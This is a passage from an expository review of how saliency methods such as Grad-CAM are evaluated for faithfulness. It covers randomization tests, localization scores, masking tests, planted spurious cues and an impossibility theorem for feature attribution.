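The weight test has become routine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it because its new method's maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, which was the original reason for the test. On 100 ImageNet images, the correlation between the maps before and after full randomization was 0.28, so the resemblance was mostly superficial.

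*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder's objections and treats the randomization test as a complementary diagnostic. It randomizes only the last three layers of a VGG-16, so some similarity between the maps before and after randomization is expected, but SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, had a rank correlation of about 1.00. A map that does not respond to the classifier at all is hard to defend, even when the lower layers are intact. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) instead compares the backward computations that produce the maps, which can distinguish a trained network from a randomized one even when their heatmaps look alike.

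In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 network to recognize crop diseases from photographs of leaves, then randomized it from the top down. They tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image. The table gives the mean rank correlation between each method's maps after randomization and its original maps.

| Randomized part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
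|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.145 | 0.234 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Grad-CAM clearly passes here. The 0.39 in the first row fits Binder's argument well. MobileNetV2 has a CAM architecture, so randomizing the classifier changes only the weights of the feature maps, and any remaining similarity must come from the maps themselves. Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map remains after the classifier is randomized. However, they computed the map from absolute gradients, and dropping the signs also made integrated gradients look worse in 2018. The sample is only 40 images, all of apple leaves.

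Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured how much Grad-CAM maps change when the pixels of the image are shuffled. They report a sensitivity of 0.000 for two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, compared with 0.026 to 0.101 for convolutional networks. Because they left the weights unchanged, the 0.000 scores do not show that Grad-CAM fails a weight randomization test. The scores also do not establish that the pattern in the maps stayed the same, because the distance they measured between the two maps depends on how large the maps' values are, and those values may only have been tiny.

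They also randomized the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and scored each method as 1 minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.69 on ViT-B/16 and 0.57 on ViT-L/16, so its maps on transformers do depend on the weights. Grad-CAM changed less than the other four methods on all eight networks, but this does not make it the least faithful, because a smooth map can keep more of its correlation than a noisy one for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

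## What localization scores, masking tests and planted cues show

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize trains by the tracks under them. A faithful map marks the tracks and misses the train. Researchers often score maps by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by the map and the object's outline by the total area they cover. The faithful map scores close to zero, while a map of the whole train scores close to 1 even though the classifier relies on the tracks.

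Draelos and Carin, who give this example, conclude that nobody should judge an explanation by overlap. The right comparison would be with the locations the network used, but people cannot draw those by hand. If they understood the network well enough to do so, they would not need the map. Scoring by overlap also assumes that the classifier relies on the object, and a main reason for wanting explanations is the suspicion that it may not.

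In Draelos and Carin's own tests on PASCAL VOC, the less faithful method scored slightly higher. Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 31.8% on the modified ResNet-34 and 29.4% on the modified DenseNet-121, against 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM, whose maps are exact for both networks. The difference varied by class. On the DenseNet, HiResCAM overlapped better with birds (31.4% against 25.4%) and Grad-CAM with potted plants (19.2% against 14.8%). Draelos and Carin suspect that averaging the gradients spreads heat beyond the regions the network used, which happens to cover more of the object.

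They accept that IoU can tell us about the network only when the explanation method is provably faithful, and they read HiResCAM's low scores as a sign that their networks relied partly on the background. This is weak evidence, because IoU also falls when a network relies on a small part of the object, such as a dog's face.

### Grids of images

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) uses localization tests that do not penalize a map for marking the tracks. In one of them, the Grid Pointing Game, taken from earlier work, four photographs of different classes form a 2-by-2 grid. The network must classify each photograph with at least 99% confidence when shown alone. The score for a chosen class is the share of the map's positive heat that falls in the right photograph, so an even spread scores 25%. Heat on the train or the tracks counts as correct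 because both are in the same photograph.

The grid controls for context, but the other photographs can still contain evidence for the class being explained. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the score for the other breed, and a heatmap that highlights that fur may be faithful. Rao's team therefore designed a stricter test, DiFull, in which the network processes the four photographs separately and has a separate output for each, so the other three cannot affect the score. The team also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

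Grad-CAM marked both corners because it averages the gradient over the whole grid. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each cell, avoided this error. Taimeskhanov's team found the same error when they disconnected part of a network. The error need not occur in an ordinary ResNet-18, one of the two networks in Rao's tests, because that network has a CAM architecture until someone gives it separate outputs.

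Localization scores also depend on the layer at which a method is applied. Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where it only has to explain the end of the network, and integrated gradients at the pixels, where it has to explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues computed both at the last layer, integrated gradients localized about as well as Grad-CAM in the grid game. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from having less of the network to explain.

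These tests can detect when a map highlights the wrong photograph but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, not whether it highlights the right part of the correct one. In a photograph of a train, a map that highlights the train would get the same score as one that highlights the tracks.

### Masking tests

Masking tests need no outline of the object. In a deletion test, researchers hide the hottest patch of the image, run the network again and record the probability of the class, then repeat with the next hottest patch until the whole image is hidden. A small area under the resulting curve is good, since hiding important patches should make the probability fall fast. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the hottest patches first, so a large area is good.

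Suppose a network starts with a probability of 0.9 for an image with three patches. If hiding the patches one by one in the order one map ranks them gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the area under the curve is 0.33. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the area is 0.63. The first map's smaller area means it better identified the patches the prediction depended on.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used such tests to check whether better localization brings better faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumor on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a second version with an extra term in the training objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for flipping or cropping along with the image. They used no tumor outlines to train either version.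 The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest pixel lies in the tumor | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat in the tumor | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization clearly improved, but the masking tests disagreed with one another, and the changes in insertion and deletion scores were smaller than the standard deviations across the splits. The experiment therefore shows no consistent gain in faithfulness, although faithfulness may still have changed. It covers one dataset, one architecture and one random seed.

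For pituitary tumors, both versions were over 94% accurate, yet the hottest pixel was in the tumor in fewer than 13% of images. The networks may have used information outside the tumor, which earlier work had shown can predict tumor type in this dataset, or the heatmaps may have misplaced the evidence the networks used. Akter and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The original paper's main evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful also comes from masking. Selvaraju and colleagues hid patches of 2,510 PASCAL images, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting "occlusion maps" with several kinds of saliency map. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

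Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 is low on a scale where 1 means the same ranking, and the comparison included no simple baseline, such as an edge detector or a blob in the center. Guided Grad-CAM scored highest, at 0.261, but later failed the 2018 randomization tests. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over CAM may come from the rebuilt network that CAM needs, since the two methods nearly coincide on a CAM architecture. The result supports only the modest claim that Grad-CAM's ranking of regions partly matched the effects of hiding them, and did so better than the rankings from competing methods.

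*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), by Yilun Zhou (not Bolei Zhou), Booth and colleagues, points out that masking can miss features that substitute for each other. If a network answers "bicycle" whenever it detects at least one wheel, hiding the first of two wheels doesn't change the answer, so that wheel counts as useless in the test.

A more general problem is that masked images look unlike anything in the training data. When the probability falls after black squares are pasted over a photograph, the squares may have hidden evidence the network used, or the network may be reacting to the squares themselves. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of mask matters. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, then ran deletion tests, in which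 lower scores are better, on 116 scans with four kinds of mask. Three replace the pixels with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and makes the transformer ignore the masked patch.

| Order of deletion | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
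| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients, came first with black masks. Grad-CAM came first with white and minimum-intensity masks, and the two methods tied with attention masking. The differences are tiny and the confidence intervals overlap. More worryingly, no method did much better than random order with black masks, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. Attention masking did separate all three methods in the table from random order.

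Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch without creating a strange image, but it can't be used on ordinary convolutional networks. The proof in HiResCAM's favor does not cover transformers, so Grad-CAM's lead over HiResCAM does not contradict it. The classifier was right on only 57% of the scans.

Results from different papers are therefore hard to combine. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on CAM-type methods and found that evaluation remains fragmented, with different protocols for faithfulness, localization and robustness.

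### Planted cues

Researchers can also plant a spurious cue in the training data so that they know what the network relies on, but the network may ignore the cue and use the real object. To prevent this, Yilun Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, then added an artifact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image with one of the labels. No network can be expected to beat 50% accuracy without the artifact, so a network that scores above 95% must be using it.

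They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70 of them passed 95%. For these, a correct map should put nearly all its heat in the area that the artifact can change. None of the five methods tested, including Grad-CAM, did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution to the output and put 69% of its attribution in the right area when that area made up 40% of the image. Averaging the gradients cannot explain Grad-CAM's shortfall, because ResNet-34 has a CAM architecture. A likelier cause is the step from coarse cells to pixels.

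In practice, people want explanations to reveal cues they have not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations do this, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background as a cue in the training images of a single class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if this switched its answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10% for every cue and class.

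They tried three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps mark pixels, concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies, and training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For saliency maps, they tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but no CAM-type method, so the results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy.

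When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the saliency maps marked it. A user who does not know about the tag may have only images without it, and on those images no method gave a conclusive sign that something was wrong. Background blur was the hardest cue to detect, and neither the saliency maps nor concept activation revealed it reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

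The saliency maps also marked the tag for normal networks that did not rely on it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that marked only the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal one, so one could not tell from a bright tag whether the network used it.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who did not know about possible spurious cues gave the network that relied on them a median of 3 whichever explanation they saw, and 4 if they saw none. The explanations made them more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a rejection. The median fell to 2 only for people who knew about the cues in advance and used concept activation.

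Two small demonstrations differ on whether Grad-CAM reveals a network's reliance on a planted cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a colored patch and mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The Grad-CAM map for one such mistake shows the heat mostly on the sheep, so a viewer would not guess that the error came from a missing patch. In the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". Grad-CAM's hottest point was on the square in 100% of images that had one, and on the same empty corner in 92% of images that did not.

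The textbook counts the second figure as a success because the network still depends on that spot. This is reasonable, since a network can use the absence of a mark as evidence, and Yilun Zhou's team allows for this when defining the correct area. But a person who didn't know about the square would see only an ordinary corner highlighted.

### An impossibility theorem and a direct test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods cannot reliably answer the question behind these experiments: would the output change if this feature changed? The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ always add up to the difference between the output for the input $x$ and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

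$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Two models with one feature each show the difficulty. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, $f(x) = 5x$ and $g(x) = \min(10x, 5)$ both rise from 0 to 5, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 5 in both. Yet a small change to the input changes $f$ and leaves $g$ at 5. The attribution depends on the model's behavior all the way from the baseline to the input, but the question is only how the model behaves near the input.

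The theorem extends this to any pair of local behaviors a user might want to tell apart. It assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as reasonably large ReLU networks are, and that the baseline extends outside the neighborhood. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence when there is one, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly finding none. For any test based only on the attributions, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. These guarantees cover the worst case over all models in the class, so the theorem does not imply that every individual attribution is useless.

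The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to CAM or Grad-CAM. CAM's cells add up to the class score, which resembles completeness, but they are cells of the last feature maps, and in a CAM architecture the score is a linear function of those maps. Bilodeau and colleagues exclude purely linear models because most attribution methods get those right. Grad-CAM's values need not add up to the score. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable. Plain gradients are also outside it, and in experiments on three image datasets they did about as badly as SHAP and integrated gradients, close to random guessing. Those experiments included no CAM-type method.

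Their advice is to define the task precisely and then query the model. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, change the feature many times and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, and the user wants to detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ of the input. With $n$ random queries, the test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

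$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 90%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark would require about 20,000 queries for a similar result.

A user who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can often test this with far fewer images, by adding the tag to some and comparing the network's answers, as Adebayo's team did to verify its networks. But the user has to suspect the tag first, and a heatmap can sometimes prompt that suspicion. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They counted the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were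 women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.
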